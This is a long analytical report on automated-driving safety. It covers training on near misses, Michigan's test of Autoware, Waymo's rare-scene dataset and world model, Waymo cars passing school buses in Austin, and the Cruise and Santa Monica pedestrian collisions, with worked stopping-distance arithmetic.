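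But matching the number and types of crashes does not show that the simulated drivers react as real people do. If half of them notice danger too late and the rest brake too early, the two errors could cancel out in the crash rate and still train a policy to predict the wrong behavior from the car beside it. A police report usually can't show whether the simulated reactions are realistic, because it records the outcome and not how each vehicle moved in the last second.

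In the 2026 study, Liu and colleagues used later simulation software to fill a virtual copy of Mcity with traffic. Mcity is a closed test track with no natural crash rate, so the researchers compared their results with crash data from Michigan and the city of Ann Arbor. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to Michigan's 3.00. The researchers say they had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density and speeds.

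### Near misses and the 90% figure

The Michigan researchers have since moved from testing vehicles to training them. Mcity's *Self-driving cars* (July 2026) announced a study, published in *Nature Communications* earlier that year, in which they trained a vehicle on near misses as well as crashes. Liu says in Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* that near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing.

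If the same ratio held in Waymo's logs, they would contain about 150,000 near-miss examples alongside the 150 crash examples. The rarity would fall from 6.6 to about 3.6, and the theorem's minimum ratio from 3.6 million to about 3,600. But the number of near misses per crash depends heavily on what counts as a near miss. In the naturalistic study of about 3,400 American drivers, staff confirmed fewer than two per crash.

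Near misses are useful in reinforcement learning because they show that a crash can be avoided in a given scene. If a policy crashes in all 100 attempts at a scene and gets the same penalty each time, the penalties provide no basis for favoring one action over another. If it avoids the crash in ten attempts, training can make the actions from those ten more likely.

A separate project, *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024), shows how a simulator can produce such cases. The researchers trained the automated vehicle together with the surrounding cars, which gradually became more aggressive but were rewarded more for near misses than for crashes. The reward also differed between collisions, so training could still improve the behaviour of a car that had caused one. The researchers report that the vehicle improved significantly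 and suggest including more kinds of road users in future work.

The Michigan announcement reports a 90% improvement in "the vehicle's safety performance" in tests at Mcity, but a photo caption on the same page gives the figure as "up to 90%". Neither this announcement nor the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars* specifies how safety performance was measured or what baseline it was compared with.

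Both omissions matter. If the crash rate fell by 90%, a vehicle that used to crash in 60 of 100 dangerous scenes would now crash in six. If instead the share of scenes it got through rose by 90%, from 40 to 76 in 100, it would still crash in 24. An improvement over a policy trained only on crashes would show that near misses add something, but an improvement over a policy with no special training would show only that training on dangerous scenes helps. Without these details, the 90% cannot be compared with other results, such as the gains that a reward brought in Waymo's hardest scenes.

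The idea is plausible and seems to build on dense reinforcement learning. In July 2024, a Michigan laboratory released *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024). The title suggests the same line of research, though neither announcement mentions it.

### The seesaw problem

Developers who correct one fault at a time often run into what Liu calls the "seesaw problem." They find a failure and train on many variations of it, and later another side of the same problem appears, or an entirely new problem.

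A network uses the same adjustable numbers in every situation, so a correction for one scene can change its behaviour in others. Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars. The right braking level, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 if a child is about to step out and 0.1 otherwise. If the network cannot tell the two situations apart and a child appears once in 1,000 cases, training on squared error produces a braking level of about 0.1 in both, which is far too weak when there is a child. If the developers give both situations equal weight, the level rises to 0.5. The car may still hit the child, and it now also brakes needlessly when no child is there, so the driver behind may run into it.

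A network that can distinguish the situations can learn both responses, but it needs enough varied examples of each. ChauffeurNet may have had a milder form of the same problem, since it became better at passing a parked car but worse at following a slow-moving one.

The seesaw problem is also a reason to keep ordinary examples in the training data, although they bring back some of the noise that Liu and Feng wanted to avoid.

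According to Michigan Engineering, developers can respond by redesigning the network or changing the training data. A redesign takes too much time and money, so they tend to add more crashes to the data. Liu argues that a mixture of crashes and near misses works better. This may be because a near miss shows how much braking or steering was enough, so the policy is less likely to overreact. The announcement does not cover how the retrained vehicle handled ordinary traffic, where an overreaction would show up.

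### The test of Autoware

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a test of Autoware.Universe, open-source software for driving without human supervision within set limits. In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, it had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles. The average human driver in Michigan has a crash about every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times as high. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same figure.

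The researchers also tested Autoware in 14 types of situation, running each case three times. A single collision in any run meant failure, and Autoware passed six of the 14. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Person crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Person crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% |
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 51 | 71% |
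| Another vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Autoware turning right | 37 | 32% |

Many of these situations are common. In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They argue that testing should therefore cover basic driving as well as rare cases. This is sensible, but unusual conditions could still be much more dangerous than ordinary ones. If they made up 1% of driving and 10% of crashes, for example, they would be about 11 times as dangerous per mile.

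The simulated laps also exposed faults in Autoware. At a roundabout, when a car edged into its path, the software could plan a new route and then get stuck, a bug its developers later fixed. At an intersection, it stopped at a green light for a car approaching from the side because its prediction module did not account for the other car's red light.

A third fault comes closer to an ethical choice. When Autoware had priority, it did not slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver had entered its path, which caused several crashes. Liu and colleagues find this behaviour understandable but too rigid. The other driver may be legally at fault, but a vehicle meant to minimise total harm would have to yield when that prevents a crash.

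The test was not designed to examine how a vehicle distributes harm it cannot avoid. The researchers ranked cut-in cases by how hard the car would have to brake, using 11,701 recorded cut-ins as a guide, and left out cases that required harder braking than they had observed in human drivers. They measured the severity of crashes in the simulated laps by the difference in speed at impact. Everything above 15 mph went into a single top category, so a pedestrian hit at 16 mph would be in the same category as a car hit at 30 mph.

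The factor of 1,000 is probably not exact. Official crash data miss many minor collisions, while the simulation also counts impacts below 5 mph. If half of all human crashes went unreported, the factor would fall to about 500. But the researchers gave Autoware the correct position of every object, so a car relying on its own sensors might do worse. In a test with a real Lincoln and simulated traffic, Autoware braked for a car running a red light but still hit it.

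Liu and colleagues tested Autoware as a black box, which shows that outsiders can look for dangerous faults in a driving system without access to its code. Testing a commercial fleet this way would require running the company's software in the simulator or its vehicles on a test track. The result is not a crash rate for Waymo, Tesla or any other commercial fleet, and they say that Autoware may not perform as well as systems like Waymo's. Because they did not examine how Autoware's planner works, its failures are not evidence about policies trained on logged data.

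The researchers ran a small part of the test on a commercial product, a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's supervised driving system. The car drove at Mcity at about 20 mph. It faced a dummy vehicle turning left in five cases and a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk in five others, and it avoided a collision in all ten. This is encouraging, especially since Autoware hit the person in most of its simulated crossings away from a crosswalk. But a system that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about one time in 18.

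## Collecting and generating rare scenes: Waymo's dataset, its simulator and the Austin school buses

The Michigan researchers created dangerous situations by making simulated cars behave aggressively. Waymo, which has a large fleet, has also searched its recordings for unusual scenes and generated new ones with software trained on video. In the same period, its cars repeatedly mishandled school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, a rare situation with a clear rule.

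### Searching six million miles

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded segments that Waymo released for training and testing end-to-end systems. Each segment lasts 20 seconds and contains video from eight cameras, the car's recent movement, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to about 22. Some segments show people driving and others show Waymo's own software, so a policy trained to copy them is partly copying that software.

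The researchers found the segments by combining hand-written rules with an AI model that interprets text and images. The rules used labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the logs, such as the position and path of each road user. A scene could qualify if a cyclist lost control nearby, a worker in uniform was directing traffic or an animal was on the road.

The researchers ran this search on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. It kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of what the search found, leaving 0.03% of the driving, or roughly 2,100 miles.

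These scenes are rare, but much more common than crashes. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would drive through nearly four miles of them each year, but at Michigan's average rate would have a crash only about once in 28 years. Many of the scenes also aren't urgent. A driver may have half a minute to deal with a closed road and a diversion, for example. The collection includes pedestrians who force the car to react suddenly, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many segments are emergencies, because its largest group, driving straight on, mixes ordinary lane-following with hard braking and swerving.

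Xu and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to rate the rarity of scenes from several public datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. Their own dataset scored well above the others, and the top tenth of its scenes averaged about 93. The ratings reflected complexity and risk as well as unusual objects, so a strange scene can score high without being dangerous.

### Three rated paths instead of one recorded path

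If a scooter falls off the truck ahead and the recorded driver brakes, a policy that moves into an empty lane gets a large error on most open-loop tests, even though both reactions may be reasonable.

Xu and colleagues also criticise the NAVSIM score, which DriveDPO used to train its policy. Calculating the score requires the positions and future paths of other road users, which are hard to establish for a flock of birds. The score also heavily penalises leaving the road, even when driving partly off it is the safest response to an emergency.

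Trained people instead rate several possible paths for the car. They watch the segment and pick the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths from there, and software reduces them to a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. The raters subtract 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor progress. If a path has several problems, they may subtract more.

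Under the standard deductions, a path that brakes late and hits a pedestrian loses 2 points for safety and 2 for reaction time, which leaves 6. A path that brakes late and scrapes a parked car also gets 6. A rater would presumably use the discretionary deduction to separate the two, but the published rules do not specify how much worse it is to hit the pedestrian, so each rater has to decide.

The rated scenes also exclude the hardest choices. At least one path in each scene must score 6 or more, the researchers' minimum for a safe and feasible path. If a car can only hit either a cyclist or a pedestrian, no path should qualify. Like near misses, the rated scenes can therefore teach a policy only how to avoid a crash, though they may include a safe path that the recorded driver missed.

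Unlike a driver, the raters can also see what other road users did next, so a path may look safe only because a pedestrian jumped back in the recording. The replayed traffic in Waymo's reward experiment had the same problem.

### How the score works

A policy under test produces its own path, which rarely matches a rated one exactly. The Rater Feedback Score therefore allows some distance between them. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second or more, a path gets the full rating if it is within 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways of the rated path after three seconds. After five seconds the limits are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half. Outside them, the score falls quickly:

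score = human rating × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the lengthwise error divided by its limit or the sideways error divided by its limit, whichever ratio is larger. If the human rating is 10 and the policy's path is 4.8 metres too far forward after three seconds, r is 1.2 and the score is 6.3. If the path is within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 at that time, and the average is about 8.2. The test uses the best match among the three rated paths at each time and never gives a final score below 4.

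These tolerances are sensible for comparing general driving decisions, but they are too wide for an emergency. Suppose the best-rated path stops a metre short of a pedestrian. A policy whose path ends three metres further on has driven through the place where she is standing, yet it gets the full 10 points. The formula measures the distance between paths and has no separate check for collisions. It also does not score the first three seconds, and many emergencies are over by then.

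The minimum of 4 matters if developers use the score as a reward. A path that matches a dangerous one rated 1 gets 4, and so does a path that turns the wrong way at a quiet junction. Training on this score alone would reward a policy equally for either.

The starting moment may also make the test easier. Raters pick a frame in which the car has already begun to react, so the recent movement given to the policy can include the start of the braking. This is the same misleading cue as in ChauffeurNet's stop-sign example.

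### What the ratings add

The ratings measure something that path error does not. Among 19 entries to Waymo's public competition, the two measures were only loosely related. An entry called WayNet had one of the smallest average errors but a lower rater score than most of the others, while HMVLM had a larger error and a higher rater score than most.

Poutine, a vision-language model, scored 7.99, the highest among the entries with detailed reports. Its developers had used the rater score as a reward in reinforcement learning. AutoVLA, a similar model whose reward was based on path error, scored 7.56 and gained less from reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward should match the test. But the two models also used different training data. A model trained on a score should also do better on that score, so the result doesn't show that Poutine would crash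 less often.

Only 479 segments come with published ratings. The 2,037 training segments have just the recorded path, so a developer who uses them alone can only copy the person or software that was driving. The test is also open-loop, because generating realistic camera images for every move a policy might make would have taken too much computing power.

### Generating a scene that never happened

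In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates such images. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, and this one also predicts how the scene will respond to the car's movements.

Waymo started with Genie 3, a model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied set of videos, where most of the world's situations are easier to find than in one company's driving logs. Waymo then trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar measurements in the form its cars' sensors deliver.

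Engineers control a scene in three ways. They can describe it in words, for example asking for snow or nightfall. They can set the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can change what the car does, to see what would have happened if it had driven on instead of giving way. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

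This removes a limit of logged data, which contains images only from the path the car took. Methods that reconstruct a scene from those images break down when the simulated car strays too far from that path. TTNews quotes a Waymo spokeswoman as saying, more broadly, that traditional simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect".

Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic" and supports this with videos, but its announcement gives no measurements. A generated elephant can look convincing in a video and still produce lidar reflections that no real elephant would. It would be useful to measure whether the car's perception system makes the same mistakes on generated images as on real ones, and whether success in generated emergencies predicts success on the road.

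### Somebody has to decide what the pedestrian does

Even perfect simulated images would not guarantee that the people in them behave realistically. An engineer can script a pedestrian to step out and freeze, but if the engineer leaves her next move to the model, the model generates it from patterns in the videos and logs used for training. The logs contain few such moments, and online crash videos probably overrepresent the crashes that somebody thought worth posting.

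How often each behaviour appears in the generated scenes can change what a policy learns. Suppose developers generate 1,000 versions of a scene in which a pedestrian steps out close to the car. She walks on in 800 and freezes in 200. A car that steers behind her hits her only when she freezes, which is 20% of the time, while a car that brakes in its lane hits her 30% of the time whatever she does. If both collisions are equally severe, training favours steering. But if half of real pedestrians freeze, steering would hit 50% of them and braking would be better.

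Developers can test a policy against both assumptions, which is a major advantage of a simulator. They can see whether braking works reasonably well across the whole range of reactions, even if they don't know how common each reaction is. But they need those frequencies to choose the action with the lowest expected harm. The Michigan researchers could compare their simulated roundabout with police reports from the real one, but no such record exists for most of the scenes Waymo wants to invent.

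Including a type of scene in a dataset or simulator also doesn't guarantee that the cars handle it well. Flooded roads appear both in the search criteria for WOD-E2E and in the World Model's examples. Yet in May 2026 Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2026). According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into*, another recall concerned closed construction lanes on freeways. One stated cause was that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It's unclear from these recalls whether Waymo had trained the cars on such scenes, but in the flooding case the car could detect the problem and still respond wrongly.

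### A rare situation with a clear rule

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, as CBS News reports in *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. A driver who sees the lights in time needs no emergency braking and faces no moral dilemma, so stopping for a school bus is a fairly easy test of whether automated vehicles follow a rule society has chosen.

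In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its stopped school buses in the first months of the school year that began in August 2025. In one case, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Nobody was injured.

A separate incident in Atlanta, which a local television station broadcast in September, led the federal regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October. The investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), covers an estimated 2,000 vehicles. According to a later NHTSA letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, passed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

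Waymo began installing a software fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district wrote on 20 November that five violations had happened since Waymo announced the update on the 5th. Some of these may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software. The district demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon.

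Four days later, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept driving but filed a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The fix was already in the cars, so the recall mainly put the fault and its remedy on the official record.

In early December, the district also lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours collecting data on the buses' lights under various conditions. This is a small version of what WOD-E2E does, and a reasonable way to learn what the signals look like. But a parking lot doesn't reproduce morning traffic or children running for the bus. The district's head of transportation said two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's count had reached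 24.

### What happened on 12 January

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the January cases. A bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

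Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. Another vehicle passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

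The car correctly stopped at first, while others were driving past, and committed the violation only after a human answered its request for help. This makes the incident a poor example of a car copying bad drivers. It does not entirely clear the software, which needed help with a signal that the law expects every driver to recognise and accepted an answer that its own cameras could have contradicted. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

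Remote assistance was possible only because the car could wait. When a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, there is no time to consult a remote assistant in Michigan, so the software must already determine how the car responds.

### What caused the other violations

Waymo gave its explanation of the earlier cases in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed the method for predicting other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on to clear the path because its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

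By this account, a wrong forecast brought two good rules into conflict. Getting out of a bus's way helps when the bus is trying to move, but not while children are crossing. The fix gave priority to staying still for the flashing lights. A car with an ethical principle for emergencies could fail the same way if a wrong prediction triggered another rule that overrode that principle.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this explanation does not fit the videos. He points out that many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, so they could not have stopped correctly and then changed course. He also notes that a bus with its door open is not about to leave, so there was nothing to clear the way for.

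The fault Waymo reported to NHTSA may not explain every violation, so there could be a second cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The two counts may use different criteria.

Imitation learning could plausibly have caused the violations, but no public document shows that it did. Human drivers break this rule often, and a policy that copied them could do the same. Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, about one per bus every 13 school days. But Waymo does not say in the filing how it trained the new prediction method, and misjudging what a bus will do is a different error from copying drivers who pass it. Koopman suggests that a move to end-to-end learning may have been responsible, though he labels this as speculation.

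### Better than human drivers?

In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars perform better than human drivers around school buses, and pointed to the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes him accepting that the cars' behaviour "should be better".

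Koopman replies that a good average does not excuse repeated failure in a situation that a careful driver handles easily. He wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in each specific situation. He argues that until Waymo could show this for school buses, it should have kept its cars away from them, for example by using the published bus schedules.

He also compares Waymo's violation rate with that of human drivers. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, and he puts the equivalent for human drivers at roughly 1 in 100. But a robotaxi works for much of the day and may encounter far more school buses than a private car does. If it encountered ten times as many, most of the difference would disappear. The fair comparison is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo for the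 number of such encounters for each of its vehicles.

Koopman's other comparison is harder to answer. An Austin police official said that about 98% of people who received one violation notice in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so in this respect the fleet behaves like one driver who kept repeating the offence. The shared software should also be an advantage, because a successful fix corrects every car at once.

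### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the identified incidents happened after the fix was installed. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

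The later incidents show that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards covers nearly a year. If 20 incidents had occurred in those two months and 25 in the following seven months of school, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to fewer than 4. Changes in the number of cars on the road would also affect the comparison.

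NHTSA has marked the actual total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The Austin count alone cannot account for NHTSA's majority, since at least 14 of the 24 violations reported by mid-January happened before Waymo announced the fix. NHTSA must therefore have included later incidents, incidents elsewhere or cases missing from the district's list.

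The agency will also try to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. More recordings of school buses could help if the cars failed to recognise the signals, but would do little to stop a worker in Michigan from giving the wrong answer.

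## Two collisions with pedestrians: San Francisco 2023 and Santa Monica 2026

The Waymo cars in Austin had time to stop for the school buses. In the two collisions described here, driverless cars hit pedestrians who had entered their lanes only moments earlier. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, operated the car in San Francisco in 2023, and Waymo operated the one in Santa Monica in 2026.

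### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. It was in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan beside it on the left. After their light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

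Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
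| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | – |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | – |
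| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software order a stop | – |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The car accelerated by 8 mph while the woman was in its lane, because its learned prediction module forecast that she would be out of the way in time. The forecast was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been roughly 13 metres from her when she landed, about twice the actual distance, and could have stopped in time even with the same delay before braking.

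Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for the two of them were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for that possibility, and it did not predict that either of them would enter the automated vehicle's lane, so its predictions did not trigger braking.

Whether the car could still have avoided her is disputed. Koopman, citing a calculation in Exponent's analysis, says it could have if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. From 18.4 mph, stopping takes 4.2 metres when braking at 8 metres per second squared, which leaves only 2.3 metres, or less than 0.3 seconds, for the software and the brakes to respond.

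In its summary, Exponent says that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with the distances, because the Cruise car travelled about 23 metres between the two impacts and could have stopped from 17.6 mph in about 12 metres, even after a one-second delay. Parts of the published analysis are blacked out, so outsiders can't check what the engineers assumed. Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since few people expect a car in the next lane to throw someone in front of them.

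### Why pulling over made it worse

Cruise's software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but to move the car to the outermost lane and stop there after a side impact. It worked out where the impact had been from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before the collision, the car's lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact.

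A second error then made the car move again. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the place where it had stopped. After about a twentieth of a second, the car set off and dragged the woman some 20 feet (6 metres). The software never detected that somebody was underneath, but it stopped the car when it detected the abnormal motion caused by her body resisting the wheels. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to the law firm's report. She survived with severe injuries.

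Pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions. A car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Suppose staying put carries a 1% chance of another crash with a severity of 0.3, for an expected harm of 0.003. Pulling over avoids that risk, but in one collision in 1,000 someone is under the car, and moving adds harm of 0.5. The expected harm of pulling over is 0.0005, a sixth as much. A designer comparing averages would choose to pull over, even though this is the worse option for a person under the car.

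The designer could avoid this trade-off by making the car check for a trapped person first. Cruise's car had some of the information it needed, because the woman's lower legs were visible to its left-hand camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

The car could also have waited. Remote workers in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw the woman on the bonnet in a delayed video, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move, and he writes in his later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Remote workers make mistakes too, as one did in Austin, but a few seconds' delay would have had little downside here.

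Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Given a side impact and a faulty map, the car did what its designers intended. The engineers say an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking, so the car was not copying bad drivers. Designed responses, like learned ones, can therefore fail in situations nobody planned for. A policy trained on logged data might have done no better, because the logs contain almost no examples of a driver with a person under the car.

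California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that poor internet connections had interfered with the video in several meetings.

### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

The Waymo collision happened at about 8:30 a.m., as parents were dropping children off at an elementary school. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school camera.

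The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north, empty, at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right front headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

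According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car in Santa Monica detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's report to the regulator, records hard braking and a speed of 6 mph. No public document gives a timeline of this collision as detailed as the one for San Francisco.

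The available information does, however, allow an estimate. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 8 metres per second squared takes 3.2 metres and 0.6 seconds. If the software and brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covered another 1.5 metres first. The girl would then have come into view about 4.7 metres ahead, about 0.8 seconds before the car hit her.

### The attentive driver in Waymo's model

Waymo says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Its post does not name the model, but the description fits NIEON, which the company has used for such comparisons since 2022. The name stands for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, so the model leaves out drunk drivers and people looking at their phones.

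In NIEON, reaction time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures it from the moment something happens that contradicts what the driver expected. If the car in front slows gradually, the evidence builds up slowly and the driver responds later. The predicted response is faster when a child runs out, because the danger is obvious almost immediately. Another part of the model determines how the driver brakes or steers.

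The researchers fitted the reaction times to crashes and near misses from SHRP 2, a study that put cameras in the cars of about 3,400 Americans. The benchmark therefore depends on the same kind of scarce recordings that a driving policy would need to learn about emergencies. These recordings are better suited to setting a benchmark than to training a policy, because measuring how quickly people react does not require judging whether they reacted well.

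NIEON is also a fairly demanding standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 16 simulated crashes where the vehicle had to respond to someone else's actions, the NIEON model avoided 10 and Waymo's software avoided 12. Both did far better than the real drivers, although all the researchers worked for Waymo.

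The 14 mph figure is plausible but sensitive to small changes in when the driver brakes. Braking from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres, two metres less than braking from 17 to 6 mph. A human driver who braked as hard as the car and hit the girl at 14 mph would have started braking about 0.26 seconds later than the car did. A driver another tenth of a second slower would have hit her at 16 mph, and one a tenth of a second faster at under 12 mph. Waymo does not give a reaction time, a braking rate or a margin of error for this case.

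If the estimate is right, the benefit was substantial, because a car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph. But the comparison assumes a human driver in the same place at the same speed, so it doesn't account for whether a careful driver would have been going that fast.

### The speed before the emergency

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it needs to brake:

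stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 metres during a 0.2-second delay and another 3.6 metres while braking at 8 metres per second squared, so it stops in 5.1 metres. The table compares three speeds, each with that delay and with a one-second delay, which is reasonable for a surprised human. It also shows how fast the car would be going when it hit a child who appeared 4.7 metres ahead.

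| Approach speed | Stopping distance, 0.2 s delay | Impact speed | Stopping distance, 1 s delay | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.1 m | no impact | 5.7 m | 9 mph |
| 17 mph | 5.1 m | 6 mph | 11.2 m | 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 10.0 m | 21 mph | 19.0 m | 25 mph |

Even the fast-reacting car hits her at 21 mph if it is travelling at 25 mph, but from 10 mph it stops with more than two metres to spare. The human driver with a one-second delay hits her at every speed, so reaction time still matters when the car is moving slowly. But the attentive driver implied by Waymo's claim would start braking about 0.46 seconds after she appeared, and from 10 mph would stop in about 3.3 metres and miss her.

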